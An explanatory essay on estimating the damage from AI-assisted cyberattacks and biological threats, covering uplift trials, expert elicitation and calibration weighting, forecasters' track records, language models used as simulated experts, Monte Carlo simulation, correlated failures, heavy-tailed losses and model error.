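The trial is good evidence against the idea that the AI of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about the risk, which depends on a few unusually able and determined people rather than the average student. Newer models had also overtaken those in the trial by the time the results came out in February 2026, and current ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute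 gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, described AI as already helping non-experts with laboratory work that would have been out of their reach. That is more optimistic about AI's usefulness than Hong's main result, though it doesn't clearly conflict with the faster progress on individual steps.

Studies done on a computer are cheaper but leave out the physical work, so they cannot show whether a beginner could, for example, keep cells alive. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers had ten people without a scientific background answer written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Many of the questions came from the same benchmarks that testers give to AI models. Such a study can show whether a beginner gets as much out of a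 model as a professional tester does.

There is less evidence of this kind for cyberattacks. The phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only one step of an attack. In a fuller trial, researchers could ask a few hundred security students to break into a simulated network, give half of them AI, and compare how many in each group got in. Murray and colleagues prefer such trials in principle, but they chose benchmarks because trials are expensive, cover only the AI models that exist at the time, and are sometimes impossible. For example, a government is unlikely to let its best hackers take part in one.

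### Records of real misuse

Real cases are the strongest evidence that AI adds to harm, because they include what tests leave out, such as alert defenders and criminals who lose interest. The largest collection SaferAI mentions, of more than 12,000 incidents involving AI, is private. Researchers working with Google's threat intelligence teams used it to identify common types of attack. With experts, they looked for the steps that take at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, and measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. Murray and colleagues say that future versions of their models could use privileged data of this kind.

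Public records are much less detailed. In late 2026, for example, Engadget reported that an AI-powered hack had disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. To use that in a risk model, an analyst would need to know whether the AI found the way in, wrote the malware or only helped with routine tasks. Jackson and colleagues note that the main public trackers of software flaws usually don't record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources have confirmed it. They also warn of bias in which cases become public, because AI developers may publicise only the misuse they stopped.

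An analyst also can't measure what AI adds just by comparing this year's attacks with last year's. Murray and colleagues point out that AI models and attack statistics are changing at the same time, so it is hard to attribute a rise in attacks to any particular level of AI ability. Better defences could also hide a real effect. If AI doubled the number of attempts while new software halved their chance of success, the number of successful attacks would stay the same. The analyst would still have to estimate how many attacks would have succeeded without AI, and experts are usually the only source for that estimate.

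## Asking experts for the numbers that data cannot give

Someone has to estimate how often a gang would gain administrator rights with an AI model that does not exist yet, because there is no data to look up. People tend to be overconfident when they give a probability without preparation, and in a meeting they also drift towards the view of whoever speaks first. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from experts and combining them, reduces both problems. Nuclear engineers have long used it for events too rare to count. But it can't replace evidence, because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, experts with no data to start from struggle to give informed judgements.

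### Two ways to question a panel

SaferAI used a procedure called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and, between rounds, learn what the others think.

1. Each expert studies the evidence and answers alone, giving reasons.
2. The experts compare answers, and a facilitator asks them to explain the differences.
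3. Each expert answers again, separately.
4. The organisers combine the second set of answers.

Each answer has four parts. For the gang above, an expert might give 55% as the lowest plausible chance of success, 90% as the highest and 70% as the best guess. The expert then states a confidence, perhaps 80%, that the true value lies between 55% and 90%. Many surveys instead fix the confidence in advance, for example by asking for a 90% range, and people usually make that range too narrow. Murray and colleagues chose the four-part question because it reduces this overconfidence.

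The discussion helps mainly by exposing misunderstandings. If one expert says 60% and another says 95%, the second may have assumed that the gang already has an employee's password. Once they notice this, they can at least answer the same question in the second round. People may also shift their estimates towards the group's for worse reasons, such as deference to a senior colleague, so it helps that they give their final answers on their own.

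SaferAI gave all its experts equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which weights experts by how well they answer "seed" questions. These are asked alongside the real questions, and the organisers know the answers but the experts do not. For each seed question, an expert gives a middle value and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true answer. Over 20 seed questions, the true answer should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range about twice.

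Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, and it falls sharply with overconfidence. An expert whose ranges miss the truth four times in 20 scores about 0.62, while one who misses eight times scores about 0.006 (assuming that the errors fall evenly above and below). Cooke multiplies this by a score for how informative the ranges are, so experts can't earn a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. If the two experts' ranges were equally informative, the first would get about a hundred times the weight of the second, and the organisers might well drop the second altogether.

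In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested whether weighting experts by their performance on seed questions improves the combined answers. They took 33 past studies, set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the results on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. The weighted answers were much more informative, though somewhat less well calibrated. Cooke was checking his own method, and the test could use only seed questions, because the answers to the questions of interest seldom become known. The result is still a good reason to weight experts by performance wherever suitable seed questions exist.

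Seed questions for AI are scarce. A question about last year's ransom payments tests what an expert knows about crime, but not whether the expert can judge what AI adds. The unpublished result of a trial that, like Hong's, compares outcomes with and without AI would make an excellent seed question, but very few such trials have been run.

### What SaferAI's panel disagreed about

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They considered only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small businesses. Even so, each of the 50 estimates had four parts, so an expert who completed both rounds supplied 400 numbers and the reasoning behind them. The workload probably explains some of the refusals. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, led the discussion between the rounds.

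Murray and colleagues found that the experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI model became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100%. If a step succeeds 60% of the time without AI, an AI model can multiply its success rate by at most 1.67, which limits how much experts can disagree. Quantities have no such limit, so one expert could expect 250 gangs and another 2,500.

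Those two experts would differ tenfold in the damage they predict, while two who put the probability of a step at 70% and 80% would differ by only a seventh. SaferAI's analysts would therefore learn most from resolving disagreements about quantities. They may need different experts for this, because someone who knows how to break into a network doesn't necessarily know how many people will take up extortion. A criminologist might make a better guess.

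Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. Experts should do this, because disagreeing with the group is a reason to doubt one's guess. For each expert, the team calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the range always widened with distance, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

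The expert at 0.08 was about as confident in unusual answers as in conventional ones. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove the expert was wrong, because the group could be mistaken instead. To find out, SaferAI would have needed to score its experts on questions with known answers. The team gave them simple calibration exercises as preparation but didn't use the results to weight their answers.

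Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert put a parameter at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same figure for all five levels of AI ability. In a panel of nine, one such answer can noticeably shift the average.

### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

For biological weapons, researchers have asked larger panels directly about the final harm instead of about each step. In one study, they surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. They asked how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how the answer would change under various assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the median expert's answers.

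| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The institute's 0.3% baseline is the experts' forecast for 2028, assuming whatever AI they expected by then. The gap between 0.3% and 1.5% is therefore the effect of AI advancing faster than they expected. The full uplift from AI, compared with a world without it, could be larger.

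The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop users from getting round an AI model's restrictions, and a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that the two together would remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk, or 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points. This is probably the study's most useful result, because an expert who overestimates every figure tenfold would still get the proportion right. It assumes that companies can make the restrictions hold.

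The figures that depend on AI's progress quickly became outdated. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Given that result, the median expert's answers, taken literally, implied a risk of about 1.5%.

The institute's next survey, which began after August 2025, did not produce a similar figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for the chance of a slightly broader event, an outbreak in 2028 that killed 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3%. The panel was different, so perhaps nobody had changed their mind. But people may also think a test result matters more when they imagine it than when it arrives. That would be a problem for SaferAI's method,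 which depends entirely on asking experts what would follow if an AI model could solve a certain task.

The median also doesn't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. A government might reasonably ignore a 0.005% risk but spend heavily to reduce a 1% risk.

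### Why MIT's figures are so much higher

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a broader survey with far more alarming results. In this Delphi study, 272 experts, including academics, policymakers, company risk managers and staff of AI safety institutes, considered 24 kinds of risk, from biased algorithms to weapons. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, they still put five risks above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, and all 24 above 5%.

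The meaning of the 10% depends on the definition of "catastrophic", which could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A reader who pictures a million deaths will badly misread the figure. By some estimates, cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so AI could add $100 billion over five years without most people noticing a catastrophe.

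MIT also reports averages, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If eight experts out of ten say 2% and the other two say 45%, the average is 10.6% but the median is 2%. Both figures are valid, since the median shows what a typical expert thinks and the average takes into account the higher estimates of the worried minority.

The 18 figures are also hard to combine. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If they all described the same few disasters, the chance could be close to 10%. The categories do overlap, since an AI-designed weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". An analyst therefore could not put the 10% figures directly into a risk model.

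The survey is more useful for setting priorities. The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Competition and concentrated power hardly feature in the models SaferAI and others have built so far.

### Whose judgement has held up

Superforecasters have a poor record on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

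Some forecasts were far off. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

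But forecasters have also made the opposite mistake when predicting how much AI helps people do things. Before Hong and colleagues reported the results of their laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters how many beginners would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
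| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The biosecurity experts came in between. The groups were small, so their order could be partly luck. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts in the institute's earlier tournament did about equally well overall on 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

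These two kinds of error are compatible, because the trial measured what beginners could do at a laboratory bench and FrontierMath measures what AI can do by itself. Forecasting next year's damage requires guessing both how capable AI will be and what criminals will do with it. On this record, the first guess is likely to be too low and the second may be too high, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. Forecasters do not always overestimate AI's effects, however. Todd found that they had also underestimated AI companies' revenue, though they were right that employment and GDP would change little by now. SaferAI's method avoids guessing how capable AI will be by using test scores instead.

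After the trial, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that if researchers repeated the trial with newer AI models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts look too low to me given how AI has improved, and the forecasters may have overcorrected.

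Parry and colleagues also tried something close to Cooke's method. They ranked the forecasters by accuracy on 12 laboratory questions with known outcomes and looked separately at the best 15. The median risk estimate in that group was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. The middle half of the group's estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, so the most accurate forecasters evidently did not agree much more closely about epidemics than the forecasters as a whole.

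### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI's nine human experts covered one attack. For the other eight attacks, a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated what AI adds by playing five different cybersecurity experts. One was a "red team operator", who breaks into companies' systems at their request to test the defences. Each simulated expert received the baseline figures and a description of the hardest task that the imagined AI model could solve. It then broke the task into steps, made a first estimate, checked it for over- or underconfidence and gave a final figure with reasons.

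Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the human panel on the small-business ransomware model. Their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average and never more than 15% apart. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if the estimates for the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack were each half as large, the total damage would be an eighth as large.

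The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because everyone saw the same baseline and AI can only raise a success rate from there towards 100%. If a step already succeeds 70% of the time, a guess of 85% is at most 15 percentage points from the answer of any expert who expects AI to help. A fairer test would compare the simulated experts with a simple rule, such as always guessing halfway between the baseline and 100%, as well as with people.

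The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Five roles played by one language model are likely to share its blind spots, so this agreement may not mean that they were right. They were less consistent than the humans in other ways. Their stated uncertainty was a poorer guide to how far their estimates were from the group's, and they sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though the exercise assumed that this model could do everything the weaker one could. (Murray and colleagues suggest that the official ranking of the tasks, rather than the simulated experts, may have been wrong.) A second round of estimates, which usually helps people, made no significant difference.

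Sometimes the ranges gave misleading results even when the best guesses were sensible. The damage from a rare kind of attack might most likely be $1 million but could reach $50 million, and that possibility raises the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which could lower the average and make it seem that AI made the attack less harmful.

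Using AI to judge AI is circular here. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the Cybench hacking tasks as its "state of the art" level, and the same model estimated how dangerous an AI with that score would be. An AI model also helped rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty. If language models systematically misjudge what makes hacking hard, that error could affect both the difficulty scale and the estimates based on it. A developer that used its own model to assess its own products would also have a motive to prefer a model that gave low estimates, and these simulated experts already gave lower estimates than people did.

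AI has become much better at forecasting in general since SaferAI's study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its standard test, although the human forecasts they were compared with dated from 2024. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

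Unfortunately, risk models need a different kind of forecast. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, found that no entrant, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. No such price exists for the number of ransomware gangs in a world with better AI. That question is also conditional, because it is about what would happen if AI reached a certain level. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the AI systems of about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that specialists still rated AI below top superforecasters on the conditional ones. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress.

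The best argument for using simulated experts anyway is that without them there would often be no estimate. Human panels are slow, and SaferAI had thousands of figures to fill in. AI can redo the estimates whenever a new model comes out. An analyst can also change one detail, such as the attackers' skill, and see whether the estimates move in the right direction, as they did in SaferAI's tests.

Simulated experts are also easier to score. Developers of forecasting systems can give an AI only the information available at some past date and check how well it predicts what happened next, which is impossible with a person who remembers the answer. In principle, analysts could put hundreds of seed questions to language models from several companies and use Cooke's method to weight the models, provided the answers were not in their training data.

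For now, I would use simulated experts to estimate probabilities and to find the parameters worth debating, but I would not rely on them for quantities. SaferAI had a human expert review all the simulated estimates for implausible values, but a reviewer who sees an estimate first is prone to anchor on it. I would instead choose 20 of the estimates at random and ask human experts the same questions without showing them the AI's answers. With four numbers per estimate, each expert would give 80 numbers in a single round, a fifth of what SaferAI asked of its panel.

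## Combining the estimates: dependence, extreme losses and model error

The experts' answers give an analyst a range for every parameter, which the analyst must then combine into one estimate of the damage. A computer can easily multiply the ranges together, but the result depends heavily on assumptions the experts may never have discussed, such as whether the steps of an attack tend to succeed together and how much damage the worst attacks cause.

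### From ranges to distributions

Take the expert who guessed that a gang would gain administrator rights 70% of the time, and who was 80% confident that the true figure lay between 55% and 90%. To simulate this, the analyst needs a likelihood for every value, including those outside the range. Murray and colleagues fit a Beta distribution, a curve that covers only values from 0 to 100% and so never produces an impossible probability. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape:

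likelihood of p ∝ p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

With α = 8 and β = 4, the curve peaks at 70% and puts 79% of its weight between 55% and 90%, which is close to what the expert said.

For quantities such as the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution. This is a Beta curve stretched to run from a lowest value *a* to a highest value *b*, with its peak at *m*, and its average is:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

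They treat the expert's best guess as the peak, because people find it easiest to name the most likely value. But the most likely values can't simply be multiplied together. Suppose an expert's best guess is that AI leaves the number of gangs unchanged, though it could halve the number or multiply it by five. The average is then (0.5 + 4 × 1 + 5) / 6, or 1.58 times the baseline. If the expert gives the same answer for the number of attempts and for the damage per attack, multiplying the best guesses gives no increase in damage, while multiplying the averages gives roughly four times the baseline damage.

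Monte Carlo simulation takes the whole curves into account. In SaferAI's version, the computer:

1. picks one expert at random
2. draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves
3. multiplies the values to get one possible figure for yearly damage
4. repeats this many times and records the spread of results

The first step keeps each expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack, while another thinks it changes none of them. If the computer takes all three estimates from the same expert each time, half the results show eight times the baseline damage and half show no change, for an average of 4.5 times the baseline. If it chose an expert separately for each factor, only one result in eight would show the eightfold increase, and the average would fall to 3.4 times the baseline.

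More draws make the arithmetic more precise but don't improve the inputs, a limit that Touzet and colleagues describe as "garbage in, garbage out". The simulation does show how uncertain the experts are. In Murray and colleagues' results, the spread of possible damage widened in almost every scenario as the imagined AI became more capable. Knowing any one of the four factors exactly would not have removed most of that spread.

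### Uncertainty about the average and variation between years

The spread in SaferAI's results comes from not knowing the true values of the parameters (epistemic uncertainty). Damage also varies by chance from year to year, even when the parameters are known (aleatory uncertainty). In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues leave out this second kind to keep the models simple. Their curves therefore describe the average damage per year, not what might happen in a particular year.

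The omission hardly matters for common attacks. If gangs carry out about 240 successful ransomware attacks a year, each costing $1 million, chance alone would usually move the total by only about 6%. But suppose a state sabotages a power grid once every ten years on average, at a cost of $10 billion. The average damage is $1 billion a year, and an analyst who was sure of the frequency and the cost would draw SaferAI's curve as a single spike at $1 billion. But most years would have no damage, and a few would have $10 billion or more. The paper's abstract gives "X% probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages" as an example of the kind of claim the method allows. For rare attacks, the simulation supports that claim only if "annual cyber damages" means the long-run average.

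The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different responses. Suppose analysts estimate a 10% chance of a $10 billion attack next year. If this is because attackers get a lucky opening about once a decade, there is a 65% chance of at least one attack in the next ten years, and research cannot show in which year it will come. Alternatively, there may be a 10% chance that attackers have found a method that works every year. Then there is a 90% chance of no attacks over the decade and a 10% chance of ten attacks. Testing the suspected method could show whether it works before anyone spends money on defences.

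To separate luck from ignorance, an analyst can run one simulation inside another. The outer one draws a set of parameters, and the inner one uses that set to simulate many separate years. Each set produces a curve showing how likely a year's damage is to exceed a given amount, and together these curves form the family that Kaplan and Garrick wanted. Touzet and colleagues describe the risk analyst Paté-Cornell's six-level scale of analysis, which puts such a family at the top and a single curve that mixes luck with ignorance one level below. Models as small as SaferAI's need little extra computing for this. The greater burden is on experts, who must estimate how much the damage varies between attacks as well as how unsure they are of the average.

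### Steps that succeed together

Suppose an attack has five steps and each works 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack works with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, about once in 3,000 attempts.

Now suppose a hidden factor affects every step. In a fifth of cases, perhaps because the target has no security staff, each step works 80% of the time. In the other four fifths, each works 5% of the time. Each step still works 20% of the time on average (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05), so data on the individual steps would look exactly the same. But the chance that all five succeed is now:

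0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.066

That is about 200 times the earlier figure. Almost all of it comes from the favourable cases, where all five steps succeed about a third of the time.

An expert could allow for dependence between the steps by estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. Success at the first step is a sign that conditions are favourable, so the later estimates should be much higher.

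| Step | Average over all cases | Given that every earlier step succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 65% |
| 3 | 20% | 79% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| Whole attack (product) | 0.03% | 6.6% |

SaferAI asks its experts to assume that the previous step succeeded. This works if they remember that a gang at step four has already got past three obstacles. An expert who thought only about the latest obstacle would answer 65% for every step after the first, which gives 3.6% for the whole attack, about half the right answer. If an expert forgot the condition altogether, the estimate for the whole attack would be 200 times too low.

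AI is a likely source of such hidden factors. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models assume independent parameters and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Benchmark scores support this point. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 versions of leading AI models on twelve benchmarks and found that every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models and ten benchmarks, with one factor explaining 75% of the variation. Both studies took their scores from the same leaderboard, so the second result is weaker confirmation than it would be with separate data.

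A single factor also doesn't explain all the variation in models' benchmark scores. Zhu could usually predict a model's missing benchmark score slightly better from several factors than from one, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions a second component, typical of Anthropic's Claude models, that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Tests of GPT-6 Astra showed a big improvement in exploiting software flaws but almost none in avoiding detection. The benchmark studies still show that an analyst who is unsure how capable the attackers' AI is should usually raise or lower the estimates for most steps together. They are less informative about the uncertainty that remains once the AI model's score is known, and SaferAI's estimates already take that score into account.

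Dependence can lower the risk as well as raise it. In the ransomware example, a gang that tried both phishing and a software flaw got in half the time. If phishing worked only at companies where the software flaw also worked, phishing would add nothing and the gang would get in 37.5% of the time. Dependence between layers of protection raises the risk, because an attacker must defeat every layer. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is one in ten. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many would fail under the same conditions, for instance if developers were unwilling to accept weaker performance in return for safety.

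### Modelling the dependence

If the analyst knows the common cause, the best remedy is to add it to the model. The hidden factor above becomes a variable with arrows to all five steps, and the analyst needs only three numbers: how often conditions are favourable, and the success rate with and without them. SaferAI takes this approach. The approach fails when nobody has identified the cause or when experts have no idea how common it is.

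Another remedy is a copula, a function that links several distributions without changing any of them. The computer draws linked percentiles, such as the 90th for the number of gangs and the 85th for the damage per attack, and looks up the matching value in each distribution. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) illustrates the technique with a delivery business in which AI handles forecasting, warehouse picking and transport, so a failure at one stage affects the next.

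The choice of copula matters most for extreme events. *NatPar* (2026), a paper on insurance against regional climate hazards, warns that under the common Gaussian copula, the chance of two regions reaching their extremes together falls toward zero as those extremes get rarer, however high the correlation. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, if one loss is among its worst 1%, the other has a 13% chance of being among its own worst 1%. For the worst 0.1%, the chance is only 5%. Under a t-copula with four degrees of freedom and the same correlation, it would stay above 25% however extreme the losses. An analyst who chooses the Gaussian copula out of habit therefore assumes that the very worst losses hardly ever coincide.

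Treating losses as independent is a poor assumption if thousands of companies rely on the same AI model. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) points out that one failure could cause losses across all of a provider's contracts at once. It also finds no historical data for estimating how strongly extreme AI losses are linked, which leaves only comparisons with events such as cloud outages.

Copulas also need many more numbers. Five parameters have ten pairs, and ten parameters have 45, each with a correlation that someone must estimate. The correlations must also be consistent with one another. For example, if the number of gangs rises and falls closely with both the number of attempts and the damage, then attempts and damage cannot move strongly in opposite directions. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these extra numbers may defeat the purpose of adding them. A reasonable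 compromise is to assume one common factor and estimate how strongly each parameter depends on it, which takes ten numbers instead of 45 for ten parameters. The benchmark studies suggest that this would capture much of the dependence that comes from AI.

### Heavy tails

A few very large events may account for much of the total damage. Analysts often describe such heavy tails with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an attack costs more than *x* is:

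P(damage > x) = (smallest damage / x)^k

A smaller exponent *k* means a heavier tail. For any *k* above 1, the worst fraction *q* of attacks accounts for q^(1 − 1/k) of the expected loss. The table compares two exponents for attacks that cost at least $1 million each.

| Measure | k = 1.5 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost of an attack | $1.6 million | $1.9 million |
| Average cost | $3 million | $11 million |
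| Share of expected loss from the worst 1% of attacks | 22% | 66% |
| Chance that an attack costs more than $1 billion | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Chance of at least one such attack in a year with 240 successes | 0.8% | 11% |

A typical attack costs about the same in both columns, so an analyst who had seen only ordinary attacks could hardly tell the columns apart. But in the second column, a single attack is about 15 times as likely to pass the $1 billion mark in California's law. With *k* = 1.1, a record of 100 attacks has a 37% chance of containing none of the worst 1%, in which case the recorded attacks would cost about $3.8 million on average, roughly a third of the true figure. AI could make the tail heavier, perhaps by helping one attack spread to many more victims, with little change in the median attack that most reports describe.

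Murray and colleagues think the damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, but they did not estimate an exponent. They asked experts for the average damage, so each expert had to weigh the rare disasters mentally. They acknowledge that people find this hard and that the models probably underestimate the total risk as a result. Running more simulations would not correct this, because the PERT distribution in SaferAI's models has a fixed maximum and describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of possible attacks.

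Murray and colleagues suggest modeling the tail separately. Suppose 240 ordinary attacks cost $1 million each, or $240 million a year. The analyst could add a scenario in which malicious software spreads by itself through thousands of companies, with a 1% chance each year and a cost of $20 billion. This adds $200 million to the average annual cost, nearly doubling it. Critics can then dispute the 1% and the $20 billion directly, whereas before, those guesses were implicit in each expert's estimate of average damage. Murray and colleagues add that decision-makers may prefer to see the probability that damage exceeds some amount rather than an expected loss.

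The drawback is that someone has to estimate events that nobody has seen. The average loss depends even on the maximum possible loss. With *k* = 1.1, the average would be $6 million if no attack could cost more than $1 billion, and $8.5 million if the maximum were $1 trillion. Data on ordinary attacks cannot show which maximum is right.

### When the model itself is wrong

All the distributions so far assume that the model is basically sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities this assumption can matter more than everything in the calculation. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

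P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk model estimates only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the model's argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a million, the argument is 99% likely to be sound, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is not. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes 0.99 in a million to the overall chance of catastrophe, and the possibility that it is unsound contributes 10 in a million, for a total of about 11 in a million.

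If a more careful calculation reduced the calculated probability from one in a million to one in ten million, the total would drop only from 11 to 10.1 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw would reduce the total to 6 in a million. The correction matters much less for likely events. If a model gives a 10% chance of an attack, and the chance would be 20% if the model were wrong, a 1% chance that the model is wrong raises the estimate only to 10.1%.

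A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 1% to 2% of drug doses in hospitals are wrong, even though an error can kill. The chance of a serious flaw is probably above 1% for an AI risk model that combines guesses from nine experts with new software. At 10%, the total in the example would be about 101 in a million.

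Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, even though they understood the physics and knew the stakes. A similar error in an AI risk model might be omitting an attack route, while an error of theory might be the belief that success at hacking puzzles predicts success against companies.

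The safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory shows how such an error can survive expert review. Physicists calculated that the collider had a chance below two in a billion per year of creating a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars had survived natural collisions, and nobody on a destroyed planet would be alive to observe otherwise. Two other researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion.

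The correction made the risk look smaller, which shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The total therefore depends heavily on P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. In the example above, the total would stay at one in a million if the catastrophe were no more likely when the argument failed, but would rise to about one in a thousand if the catastrophe were 10% likely in that case. Critics could say that the formula replaces a calculated number with an invented one. The best reply is that anyone who quotes the original estimate also invents a number, by treating P(X | not A) as negligible without giving a reason. *Probing the Improbable* answers the objection that uncertainty could just as well lower the risk by pointing out that when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher.

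The argument is strongest against extremely small figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No chain of human reasoning is anywhere near that reliable, so a court or government should not use that figure as the probability of disaster. AI developers could easily produce extremely small figures too by multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards, as in Dung and Mai's figure of one in ten billion.

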